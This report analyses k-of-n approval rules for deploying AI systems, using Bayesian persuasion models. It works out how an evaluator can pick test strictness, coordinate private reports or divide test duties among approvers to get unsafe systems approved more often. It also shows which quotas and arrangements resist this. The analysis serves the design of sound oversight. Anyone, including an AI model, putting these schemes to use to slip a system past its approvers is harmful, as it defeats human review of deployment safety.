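# Can an evaluator manipulate a k-of-n approval rule for deploying an AI system?

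## The approval rule, the evaluator and the tests

Under a k-of-n approval rule, each of n people or bodies votes to accept or reject a proposal, which goes ahead only if at least k of them accept it. The number k is called the quota. In artificial intelligence, the proposal is usually to deploy a system, such as by releasing a model to the public, switching it on inside a company or giving a robot a new skill. The voters, called approvers here, seldom test the system themselves. They rely on an evaluator, who runs the tests and reports the results, and who may badly want the system approved. The question is when such an evaluator can get the approvers to accept an unsafe system.

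Several technical proposals already contain rules of this kind. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a robot installs a new capability only once enough parties, such as the manufacturer, the customer and the regulator, have signed for it. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), some voters hold a veto, riskier changes need a higher quota and a more varied set of voters in favour, and an inconclusive vote is escalated. The strictest rule sets k equal to n. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) observe that many high-stakes AI deployments work this way. One failed check blocks the release, and each stakeholder answers only "accept" or "reject", based on their own minimum standard.

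### Why require several approvals

Part of the appeal is security, because if one signature can release a system, then one careless, bribed or hacked person can release it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists "dual authorization" in its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, calls for two authorised people to approve an action before it runs, as a guard against insiders, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The robot proposal generalises this to k signers, so an attacker has to compromise at least k of them at once.

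The rest of the appeal is statistical. If people make mistakes independently, a vote filters many of them out. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem to this effect in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it in modern form. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then among groups of odd size, larger ones are more likely to choose correctly, and the probability of a correct choice approaches certainty as the group grows.

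Suppose the quota is two and there are three approvers, each right 80% of the time whether or not the system is safe. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Together, the group is right 89.6% of the time and errs about half as often as any one member.

Two out of three is a simple majority, which treats both kinds of mistake alike. Other quotas trade one against the other. With the same three approvers:

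| Quota | Chance of passing an unsafe system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% |

A company that fears unsafe releases above all would choose three of three, and would then hold back nearly half of its safe systems.

### Three votes on one body of evidence

Every figure in that table assumes independent errors, which is hard to believe when all the approvers depend on one evaluator. The evaluator is often the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies whose published policies commit them to evaluating their models for dangerous capabilities (METR is itself an independent evaluator). A secret ballot does not make the approvers' errors independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence one another can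 still make the same mistake, because shared evidence pushes all their votes the same way.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, worked out how this changes Condorcet's result. In their model, the jurors' votes depend on the truth only through one common body of evidence, which each juror may misread. A larger jury averages out the misreadings but not a fault in the evidence itself. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

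Suppose the evaluator's report supports the right decision seven times in eight, and each approver independently reads it correctly nine times in ten. Each approver is then right 80% of the time, as before (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8). The second term covers approvers who misread a misleading report and are right by accident. A two-of-three majority reads the report correctly 97.2% of the time, so the vote is right with probability 0.875 × 0.972 + 0.125 × 0.028, or 85.4%. This is below Condorcet's 89.6%, and adding approvers cannot raise it above 87.5%. If the approvers simply follow the report, a vote of three is exactly as accurate as a single approver.

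Approvers who think alike are also less independent, which matters if AI models sit on the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, in 1,000 problems, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ), where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges amount to 2.2 votes, and three would amount to about 1.7. Reviewing safety is a different task from judging sentences, so the correlation on a real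 panel could be quite different.

In both studies the errors are accidental. An evaluator with a stake in the verdict can choose the evidence, and Condorcet's framework does not cover that case.

### A model of the evaluator's choice

Economists have a small model for studying whether an evaluator can manipulate a k-of-n approval rule. A system is either safe or unsafe, and the approvers do not know which. Each approver has a prior, the probability they give to the system being safe before they see any report, and an approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety at which they prefer to approve it. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to block a safe one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%; if releasing an unsafe system is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

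The evaluator chooses a test and decides who learns what about the result. A test can be anything whose result depends, at least a little, on whether the system is safe, such as a benchmark, a limited trial, or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An important property of a test is its false-pass rate, the probability that an unsafe system passes.

The running example takes its numbers from *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020), in which a government wants a committee to ban cars on certain days of the year. Here, three approvers decide whether to deploy an AI system, and two must accept. Each has a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, and an approver whose belief is exactly 50% accepts. The evaluator wants deployment whether or not the system is safe. If no report arrives, all three reject.

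How far should a "pass" move them? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

A 30% prior that the system is safe means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe system. After a pass, the odds rise to 13.5 to 7, or a probability of about 66%, and an approver who sees the result accepts. A fail is one eighth as likely from a safe system (10% against 80%), so the odds drop to 3 to 56, or about 5%.

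With this test, a pass comes up 41% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) and a fail 59%. The average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those frequencies, is 30%, the same as the prior. This holds for every test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that it is also the only restriction, so some test can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. An evaluator therefore cannot make rational approvers more optimistic on average. But approvers react only when their belief crosses the threshold, and the evaluator can choose the test that makes this happen most often.

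### Who hears what, and what binds the evaluator

A public report goes to every approver. For example, a developer might circulate one document with all the test results. A private report goes to a single approver. The head of security might get a briefing on the hacking tests while the company's lawyer gets a separate memo. Private reports give the evaluator more options because it can coordinate them, choosing jointly who hears "pass". Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, note that separate channels are never worse for the sender, who can use them to reproduce anything another arrangement allows. They also model the arrangements in between, where each receiver sees some of the channels. For example, the evaluator could copy the chief scientist in on every memo while the other approvers see only their own.

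The cases also differ in what constrains the evaluator's reports. Under commitment, the evaluator fixes the test and the reporting rule in advance, the approvers know both, and the evaluator cannot depart from them. A protocol registered before testing starts comes close to commitment if it names the tasks, the number of attempts, the passing score and the people who will receive the result. Cheap talk is the other extreme. The evaluator can report anything without penalty, nobody can check the report, and it does not bind the evaluator. An oral briefing at which the team lead tells the approvers that testing went well is cheap talk. A verifiable report lies between these extremes because it must be true but may leave things out. A table of six accurate benchmark scores is a verifiable report even if the team ran ten benchmarks.

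Commitment stops the evaluator from hiding a bad result, but it also makes a good result believable, which an evaluator who designed the test to win approval can exploit. Real evaluators may not be able to commit. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) defends the commitment assumption partly on grounds of reputation, and a laboratory that will return with another model next year does have something to lose by breaking its own protocol.

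Approvers also differ in how they vote. A sincere approver votes on their own belief about safety and ignores what the other votes imply. For example, a sincere biologist who finds the results of the biological-weapons tests reassuring votes to accept. A strategic approver votes as if their vote were pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, and takes account of what that would imply. With a quota of two out of three, a vote is pivotal only when the other two approvers disagree. So a strategic biologist would wonder why one colleague is rejecting, and whether that colleague's private report contained something worse.

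### What counts as manipulation

In this report, an evaluator manipulates the rule when its choice of test or report makes deployment of an unsafe system more likely than it would be under full disclosure. Full disclosure means that the evaluator runs the most informative test it has and shows every approver the whole result. In the running example, a perfect test exists, so full disclosure would lead to deployment 30% of the time and would never lead to an unsafe system being deployed.

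If all three approvers see the result of the test that passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, the panel deploys an unsafe system in 14% of all cases (0.7 × 0.2). An evaluator who runs this test when the perfect one is available has manipulated the rule. If nobody had a better test, the same 14% would reflect the limits of the science. The definition depends on effects, not motives, so it also covers an evaluator who picks a weak test to save money.

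Manipulation does not require lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who must by law report the full outcome of his investigation to the judge, but who chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows he made those choices to get a conviction, and she draws the correct inference from everything he shows her. He still wins more convictions than he would with a conclusive investigation. In the running example, an evaluator facing sincere approvers can in the same way raise the probability of deployment from 30% to 60%, or to 75% with coordinated private reports.

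The evaluator also doesn't have to bribe anyone or tamper with the vote. Castiglioni and colleagues contrast their manipulator, who works only by deciding "who gets to know what", with other ways of rigging an election. A two-person rule forces an attacker to corrupt two signers, but it doesn't stop an evaluator who influences signers only through the information they receive.

According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, this kind of persuasion benefits the sender when the decision-maker is not already inclined to do what the sender wants and a small change in belief would not change the decision. Both conditions hold for the three approvers, who reject at 30% and would also reject at 25% or 40%. A failed test therefore leaves the evaluator no worse off, because the approvers were going to reject the system anyway.

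## One evaluator, three approvers and a test fixed in advance

The 60% and 75% quoted for the running example assume commitment and sincere approvers. Both figures follow from Bayes' rule and a little arithmetic.

### The best public test

In the first case, all three approvers see the test result. Because they share a prior and a threshold, they all accept or all reject, and the quota makes no difference. The evaluator chooses the probability that a safe system passes and the false-pass rate.

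The first choice is easy. Failing a safe system loses a deployment and also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, so the evaluator lets every safe system pass. The false-pass rate involves a trade-off, because a higher rate lets more unsafe systems through but makes a pass less convincing. If the false-pass rate is f, an approver who sees a pass believes the system is safe with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

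This stays at 50% or more as long as f is no higher than 3/7, about 43%. At exactly 3/7, a pass leaves the approvers 50% confident that the system is safe, and they accept. The panel then deploys every safe system and three sevenths of the unsafe ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all systems. With a false-pass rate of 20%, it would deploy only 44%. With a rate of 50%, it would reject every system, because a pass would leave the approvers only 46% confident.

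Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for their prosecutor. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Two features of this example hold much more widely. The decision-maker is certain of being right when they take the action the sender likes least. Here, a fail proves that the system is unsafe. They are also only just willing to do what the sender wants. If a pass left the approvers 55% sure that the system was safe, the evaluator could loosen the test a little, pass more unsafe systems and still get their votes.

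Evaluators can tune a real test in this way by deciding how much testing to do. Suppose that red-teamers never raise a false alarm, and that each session has a one-in-four chance of exposing an unsafe system. An unsafe system then passes three sessions with probability 0.75³, or 42%, just under 3/7. An evaluator who wants deployment would schedule exactly three sessions. Two would miss 56% of unsafe systems, too many for a pass to convince anyone, while twenty would catch nearly all of them. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) gives as one example AI auditors, who choose how extensively to test a system before they certify it.

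The calculation assumes that a perfect test exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this assumption, though it sounds unrealistic, is mostly a matter of definition. If "safe" means "would pass the most informative test the evaluator could run", then that test is perfect, and the evaluator is choosing how much to blur its result.

Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical research as a field where something close to commitment exists. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and companies submit the designs of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. An evaluator who has designed the test to win approval can accept such rules. They also have no reason to break the protocol by testing further, because after a fail everyone knows that the system is unsafe, and after a pass the approvers will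 already accept.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender, here the evaluator, can never gain more than it would by committing to a test in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) finds that, under general conditions, a sender who discloses verifiable results can gain just as much without that commitment.

### Reporting to each approver separately

The evaluator could instead report privately to each approver. In the simplest arrangement, each approver gets a separate test with a false-pass rate of 3/7, and the three results are independent. An approver who hears "pass" again thinks the system is 50% likely to be safe and accepts. An unsafe system gets through if at least two of its three tests pass it, which happens with probability 3 × (3/7)² × 4/7 + (3/7)³, or about 39%. The probability of deployment is about 58%, slightly worse for the evaluator than with the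 public test, because the vote filters out some of the independent errors, as in Condorcet's theorem.

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds a similar ranking for approvers who vote strategically. In his example, a drug company must convince several groups of FDA scientists. The company does at least as well by showing every group the same tests as by running a separate test for each.

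The evaluator can do much better by coordinating the private reports. Kerman and colleagues work out the best way to do it. With the approvers named A, B and C, the evaluator sends reports with these probabilities:

| Who hears "pass" | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B only | 0 | 3/14 |
| A and C only | 0 | 3/14 |
| B and C only | 0 | 3/14 |
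| Nobody | 0 | 5/14 |

If the system is safe, the evaluator tells all three approvers "pass". If it is unsafe, then with probability 9/14 the evaluator picks two approvers at random, tells them "pass" and tells the third "fail". With probability 5/14, the evaluator tells all three "fail".

A belongs to two of the three pairs, so if the system is unsafe, A hears a false "pass" with probability 2 × 3/14 = 3/7, the same as under the public test. After a "pass", A still thinks the system is 50% likely to be safe, and still accepts. An unsafe system now gets the two votes it needs with probability 9/14, about 64%, instead of 43%. The probability of deployment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%.

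An approver will act on a "pass" only if unsafe systems produce one at most 3/7 of the time. With three approvers, the evaluator can therefore issue at most 9/7 false passes per unsafe system on average. When an unsafe system passes the public test, all three approvers receive a false pass, although two votes are enough for approval. The coordinated scheme sends false passes to only two approvers at a time, so the evaluator can get 1.5 times as many unsafe systems approved.

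Kerman and colleagues describe a way to implement the scheme with two researchers, one honest and one partisan. In the AI case, a developer might have a rigorous test team and a lenient one. The rigorous team makes no mistakes and reports to one approver, whom the developer picks at random. The lenient team passes every safe system and 9/14 of the unsafe ones, and reports to the other two approvers. An approver who knew that their "pass" came from the lenient team would put the chance that the system is safe at only 40% and would reject it. But the approvers don't know which team they have heard from, and the chance that it was the rigorous one raises their estimate to 50%.

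An ordinary division of labour can produce this pattern without anyone drawing lots. Suppose that 9/14 of unsafe systems have a single flaw, equally likely to be in hacking, biology or privacy, and that the rest have flaws in all three. Each approver sees only the tests in their own field. A system with one flaw then gets one "fail" and two "passes", and the only approver who saw the problem is outvoted. This gives the same probabilities as the table. An evaluator who wanted approval would have good reason to suggest dividing the work this way.

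### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any panel of identical approvers. Let p be their prior, t their threshold and k of n the quota. Assume p is below t, since otherwise they would accept without any report.

An approver who hears "pass" accepts if p / (p + (1 − p)f) is at least t. Rearranging this gives the highest false-pass rate that the approver will put up with:

f = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

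With a public test, the panel deploys all safe systems and a fraction f of the unsafe ones. The probability of deployment is p + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to

public reports: p / t

With private reports, every unsafe deployment requires at least k false passes, and the evaluator can hand out nf of them on average. An unsafe system therefore gets through with probability at most nf/k. The evaluator achieves this maximum by sending "pass" to exactly k approvers, whom it chooses at random. Substituting for f gives

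coordinated private reports: p × (1 + (n/k) × (1 − t)/t)

If the second formula gives more than 1, deployment is certain. With a threshold of one half, the two formulas become min(2p, 1) and min(p(n + k)/k, 1), the results Kerman and colleagues prove. Their proof uses the same reasoning as the budget. If the system is unsafe and the evaluator tells fewer than k approvers "pass", those passes are wasted because the proposal fails anyway. Any passes beyond k are wasted too.

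The private formula depends on n and k only through their ratio, so a quota of 20 out of 30 is exactly as easy to manipulate as 2 out of 3. In Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, a larger group makes better decisions. Adding approvers without raising the quota helps the evaluator. In the running example, a quota of 2 out of 4 gives a 90% probability of deployment, and 2 out of 5 makes it certain. Even with 2 out of 3, deployment is certain once the prior reaches 40%, although at that prior each approver would reject the system if they heard nothing.

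A laboratory is unlikely to propose a system that its own approvers think is probably unsafe. In a more realistic case, the approvers have a prior of 80% that the system is safe. Their threshold for approval is 90%, because they regard releasing an unsafe system as nine times as bad as blocking a safe one.

| Arrangement | Share of unsafe systems that get through | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
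| Full disclosure | 0% | 80% |
| Best public test | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Coordinated private reports, 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Coordinated private reports, 1 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

The middle column is as bad as in the running example, where the public test let through 43% of unsafe systems and the coordinated reports let through 64%. The manipulation looks mild in the right-hand column only because most of the systems are safe. A strict threshold gives little protection when the prior is optimistic.

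### What the approvers lose

In the running example the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, so we can judge the panel by how often it is right. If the approvers ignored the evaluator and refused everything, they would be right 70% of the time. With the public test, they correctly approve the 30% of systems that are safe and correctly refuse the 40% that are unsafe and fail, so they are again right 70% of the time. The test changes many of their decisions but doesn't make them right more often, because the evaluator has set it so that they are indifferent between approving and refusing any system that passes.

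With coordinated private reports, the approvers are right only 55% of the time (30% of all systems are safe and deployed, and 25% are unsafe and rejected). They would do better if they ignored the reports and refused every system. Of these schemes, only the three independent tests leave them better off than refusing everything, with 72% of decisions correct. Full disclosure would have made them right every time.

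Three approvers who each reason correctly can do worse together than if they had no information. Each approver who hears "pass" correctly infers a 50% chance that the system is safe, but only 40% of the systems the panel deploys are safe (0.3 / 0.75). Safe systems get three passes, while deployed unsafe ones get only two, so the same number of passes gets more unsafe systems deployed than safe ones. A sincere approver doesn't make this calculation, though one who considered when their vote would decide the outcome might. The scheme also depends on the approvers not sharing their reports, since a single "fail" proves that the system is unsafe.

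In the case with the 90% threshold, blocking a safe system counts as one point of damage and releasing an unsafe one counts as nine. Refusing every system causes 0.8 points of damage on average, and so does following the public test. Coordinated private reports cause 1.2 points when two of the three approvers must accept, and 1.8 when one acceptance is enough.

The obvious response is for the approvers to announce that they will reject any system that hasn't gone through the best available test. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in another paper called *Persuading Voters*, consider this and doubt that the threat would be credible. If the system passes a test that is very good but not perfect, a majority of the approvers will want to accept it, and without some outside commitment they will go back on their word. Writing the threat into a contract doesn't solve the problem either, because it is hard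 to prove in court that a test was not informative enough, whereas a quota is much easier to write down.

### Changing the quota

How much does a higher quota help? For the running example, with identical approvers, the probabilities of deployment are:

| Quota | Public test | Independent private reports | Coordinated private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 60% | 86.9% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 60% | 57.6% | 75% |
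| 3 of 3 | 60% | 35.5% | 60% |

Raising the quota steadily reduces what the evaluator can gain from coordination, and requiring all three approvals removes the gain. Under unanimity, an unsafe system is approved only if every approver receives a false pass, so the evaluator can't gain by sending false passes to only some of them. Its best private scheme is to tell every approver the same thing, which amounts to a public test.

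The public column stays the same, though, because identical approvers who see the same result all vote the same way, so requiring three signatures is no stricter than requiring one. The evaluator still chooses how hard the test is, and three sevenths of unsafe systems get through. Requiring unanimity deals with an evaluator who controls which approvers see which results, but it doesn't prevent one from choosing a weak test and showing everyone the result.

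The results are more encouraging in the middle column, where the panel has three independent tests and a unanimous vote. It still deploys every safe system, and it deploys an unsafe one in only 5.5% of all cases. An evaluator with a free choice would never agree to this, because a common report gives it 60%. So the approvers would benefit only if they could insist on separate tests and make sure the results were independent.

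Stricter approvers also help. Since a public test leads to deployment with probability p/t, raising everyone's threshold from 50% to 90% would cut deployment in the running example from 60% to 33.3%, and unsafe deployments from 30% of all cases to 3.3%. The evaluator would have to offer a better test because a weaker one would no longer persuade anyone.

### Approvers with different thresholds

Real approvers disagree about how much certainty they need. Suppose the three still have a prior of 30%, but the product lead has a threshold of 40%, the chief scientist 60% and the head of safety 90%. A public test moves all of them to the same belief. To get k votes, the evaluator has to raise that belief to the k-th lowest threshold, and it has no reason to raise it further.

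| Quota | Whom the public test has to convince | Public test | Coordinated private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Product lead | 75% | 98.3% |
| 2 of 3 | Chief scientist | 50% | 53.3% |
| 3 of 3 | Head of safety | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Here the quota matters even when all three approvers see the same test. If two of the three must approve, the evaluator designs the test for the chief scientist and can ignore the head of safety.

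Alonso and Câmara prove a broader version of this for public tests. When the approvers rank the outcomes the same way, persuading the panel is equivalent to persuading one representative voter, who becomes harder to convince as the quota rises. With only two possibilities, safe and unsafe, this voter is the k-th easiest approver to convince.

They also show that if the quota is below n, at most k − 1 approvers are strictly better off than they would be with no test and every system rejected. In the two-of-three case above, only the product lead gains. The chief scientist is no better or worse off, and the head of safety is worse off because the panel deploys systems that have only a 60% chance of being safe.

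Every approver should prefer unanimity, even the most lenient. Alonso and Câmara prove this for approvers who would all agree if they knew the truth, as these three would. The product lead loses influence under unanimity but gets a much better test. The evaluator passes every safe system whatever the quota, so a higher quota stops only unsafe systems, which the product lead doesn't want deployed either.

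This argument depends heavily on a perfect test being available. If the best available test passed 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass would raise the panel's belief that a system is safe to about 66%. The head of safety would never accept that, so a unanimous rule would block every system. Alonso and Câmara acknowledge that a higher quota can lead to too many rejections. A laboratory with mediocre tests therefore can't assume that a unanimous rule will lead to better ones.

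Akkar (2025) proves in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* that when panel members can also investigate at their own expense, letting the most demanding member decide alone is at least as good as any other voting rule. The evaluator gives that member enough information to make a private investigation unnecessary. In the example, the head of safety would decide alone.

Private reports help the evaluator less here than with identical approvers. The last column of the table uses a formula from Castiglioni and colleagues for approvers with different tolerances for false passes. The product lead will accept false passes from up to 9/14 of unsafe systems, the chief scientist from 2/7 and the head of safety from 1/21. At 2 of 3, the evaluator's best plan is to rely on the product lead's vote every time and get the second vote from one of the other two. Those two tolerances add up to 1/3, so a third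 of unsafe systems get through, compared with 2/7 under the public test. Under a quota of one, the evaluator can use all three tolerances separately, and almost all unsafe systems get through.

### More than two possibilities

So far a system has been either safe or unsafe. An evaluator can do more with a public report when there are several possibilities and the approvers care about different ones. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, which carries over to three division heads voting on an AI system. The system will help one division and harm the other two, but nobody knows which one it will help. Each head values help to their own division at 1.1 and harm to it at −1, and two of the three must accept for the system to be deployed.

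Without information, all three reject, since each expects to lose 0.3. With full information, the two losers outvote the winner. The evaluator instead runs a test that identifies one of the two divisions that will not benefit, and publishes the result. The heads of the other two divisions each see a 50% chance of gaining 1.1 and a 50% chance of losing 1, so both accept. The panel deploys the system every time, and all three heads are worse off on average than if they had rejected it.

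Private reports can achieve even more. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, four of whom must accept. One voter always accepts. The other six form three pairs, each with a different favourite state of the world, and the members of a pair accept only if they are at least two-thirds sure that their favourite state is the true one. The evaluator cannot win with a public report, because it would need votes from two pairs, and they cannot both be two-thirds sure of different states. With private reports it wins every time. It recommends acceptance to the pair whose favourite state is true, to the voter who always accepts, and to one of the remaining four at random. Any member of a pair who receives a recommendation is then exactly two-thirds sure that their favourite state is the true one, which is enough for them to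 accept.

### How hard it is to find the best scheme

The complexity of the problem gives the approvers little protection when the evaluator reports to each of them privately. For a k-of-n rule, Castiglioni and colleagues ("It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud") show that an algorithm can find the evaluator's best scheme in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The evaluator only has to decide how often to recommend acceptance to each approver in each state of the world, and a fairly small linear programme then coordinates the recommendations.

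Public reports are harder to design because every approver sees the same message, so the evaluator has to find beliefs at which k of them would approve. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result.

None of this protects a panel of three, because the hardness proof uses many approvers and many possible states of the world. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) shows that the best public scheme can be computed in polynomial time when the number of states is fixed. If a system can only be safe or unsafe, the evaluator only has to sort the thresholds and pick the k-th. Even with hundreds of states, three approvers can produce only eight combinations of "accept" and "reject", few enough for a computer to handle directly.

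## Approvers who ask when their vote decides

The 75% scheme works on sincere approvers, who vote based only on their own report. A strategic approver also considers when their vote would change the outcome.

### Why the 75% scheme fails

Suppose A hears "pass" and expects B and C to follow their own reports. If the system is safe, B and C have both heard "pass", and their two votes approve it without A. If it is unsafe, only one of them has heard "pass", so A's vote decides. A should therefore reject, which blocks an unsafe system and still lets a safe one through. Kerman and colleagues calculate that accepting after a "pass" gives A the right outcome half the time, while rejecting gives it every time.

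They identify this as an instance of the swing voter's curse, which Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described in 1996. The curse affects a partly informed voter whose vote matters only when they ought to vote against the option they favour. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's election model, poorly informed voters respond by abstaining, which leaves the decision to people who know more. An approver under a k-of-n rule can't avoid the curse by abstaining, because abstaining has the same effect as rejecting.

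How often the panel is right depends on how many of its members reason like this. If only A does, and always rejects, safe systems still get through on the votes of B and C. An unsafe system gets through only when B and C are the pair who heard "pass", which happens with probability 3/14. The probability of deployment drops from 75% to 45%, and the panel is right 85% of the time instead of 55%. If A and B both always reject, no system can get two votes, so the panel blocks safe systems too.

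When all three approvers are strategic and know it, they can settle on accepting a "pass" half of the time. A then has the deciding vote equally often whether the system is safe or unsafe, so A has no reason to prefer either answer. The panel deploys half of the safe systems and 16% of the unsafe ones, or 26% of all systems. That is fewer than under full disclosure, so an evaluator facing such a panel would do better to drop the scheme.

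Unanimous rules don't have this problem. Under a three-of-three rule, an approver's vote decides the outcome only if both colleagues accept. But the evaluator's best plan under that rule is to tell everyone the same thing, so the colleagues' acceptance adds nothing to what the approver already knows. Kerman and colleagues prove that the best scheme for sincere approvers still works when approvers vote strategically only if k equals n.

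### One vote to spare

For other quotas, the evaluator can repair the scheme by giving up part of the gain. When the system is unsafe, it sends "pass" to k + 1 approvers instead of k, so any one of them could switch to "reject" and the system would still have k votes. When the system is safe, it sends "pass" to all n approvers, which also leaves at least one vote to spare because k is below n. An approver who hears "pass" is therefore never pivotal and loses nothing by voting on their own belief.

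The probability of deployment follows from the same budget of false passes as before. With a threshold of one half, that budget is np/(1 − p) per unsafe system, and each unsafe deployment now uses up k + 1 false passes. The probability of deployment is therefore

p + (1 − p) × np / ((1 − p)(k + 1)) = p(n + k + 1) / (k + 1)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Kerman and colleagues prove that the evaluator can't do better than this when k is below n and sincere voting has to be in each approver's interest, given that the others vote sincerely. The formula is the one for sincere approvers with k + 1 in place of k, as if the quota were one vote higher.

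With two of three, k + 1 is the whole panel. The evaluator is back to telling everyone the same thing, and the probability of deployment falls to 60%. The same is true of any rule that tolerates exactly one rejection, such as four of five. Larger panels with a simple majority get less protection:

| Rule | Public test | Private reports, strategic approvers | Private reports, sincere approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
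| 2 of 3 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 5 of 9 | 60% | 75% | 84% |
| 11 of 21 | 60% | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| 51 of 101 | 60% | 88.3% | 89.4% |

One extra false pass is a large addition when the evaluator needs only two, but a trivial one when it needs 51. The figures in both private columns approach 90% as the panel grows. If the quota stays at two while the panel grows, seven approvers are enough to make deployment certain, even though all seven are strategic.

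### Votes that never matter

This repair is odd because an approver who is never pivotal has no reason to reject, but no reason to accept either. If such votes count as rational, the evaluator doesn't need a test. Suppose all three approvers accept every system, whatever they hear. None can change the result by switching, so none has a reason to switch, and every system is deployed. In *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, the published version of the work, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2024) call this outcome "unappealing" and exclude it by requiring approvers to vote on their own beliefs.

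In the three-of-five case, the evaluator's entire gain from 60% to 67.5% depends on votes that never change the outcome. Kerman and colleagues also tried a three-of-five scheme in which approvers are pivotal for both safe and unsafe systems, and it did no better for the evaluator than a public test.

The gain is also fragile. Suppose each approver who hears "pass" has a 1% chance of rejecting by mistake. In the three-of-five scheme, four approvers hear "pass" when the system is unsafe, so each of them is pivotal if exactly one of the other three rejects by mistake, which happens about 2.9% of the time. All five hear "pass" when the system is safe, so an approver is pivotal only if exactly two of the other four reject by mistake, which happens about 0.06% of the time. A pivotal approver would then be 98% sure that the system was unsafe, and should reject. The public test still works despite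 such mistakes, because everyone hears the same result and a colleague's mistake reveals nothing about the system.

Economists often exclude strange outcomes of this kind by assuming that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, show that this assumption alone doesn't help much. Their counterexample is easy to adapt to the three approvers:

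- In 99% of cases, picked at random, the evaluator tells all three "pass" without looking at the system.
- In the other 1%, it runs a perfect test. If the system is safe, it tells two random approvers "pass"; if not, it tells nobody.

The approvers know the plan but can't tell which case they are in. An approver who hears "pass" is pivotal only in the 1% of cases where the evaluator runs the honest test, and in those cases the system is certainly safe. A strategic approver therefore has a positive reason to accept, and the panel deploys 99.3% of all systems. A sincere approver would notice that a "pass" carries almost no information, remain about 30% confident that the system is safe, and reject. Asking when one's vote matters protected the panel from the 75% scheme, but here it leads the approvers to accept nearly every system. Even if approvers make mistakes 1% of the time, the evaluator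 can run the honest test in 4% of cases and still get about 97% of systems deployed.

Bardhi and Guo, in *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, reach a similar conclusion about rules short of unanimity. If the evaluator can base each approver's report on everything there is to know about the system, it can guarantee approval. It can also make approval almost certain with reports that make every approver's vote decisive some of the time and leave every approver strictly better off accepting.

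A real panel would presumably reject a protocol under which the evaluator issues passes 99 times in 100 without testing anything. Chan and colleagues exclude this counterexample for a more principled reason, which is that two passes prove the system is safe, while three leave the chance that it is safe at 30%. They require that the evidence for safety never get weaker as more approvers hear "pass". They argue that an evaluator would naturally meet this requirement by running a set of independent tests and choosing which results to show to each approver.

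Under this condition, the evaluator gains nothing by convincing more than k approvers. Every acceptance that helps to deploy a system then decides the outcome, and each approver must find accepting worthwhile given that their vote is decisive. If the approvers are identical, private reports lose their advantage, and the three-of-five figure returns to 60%.

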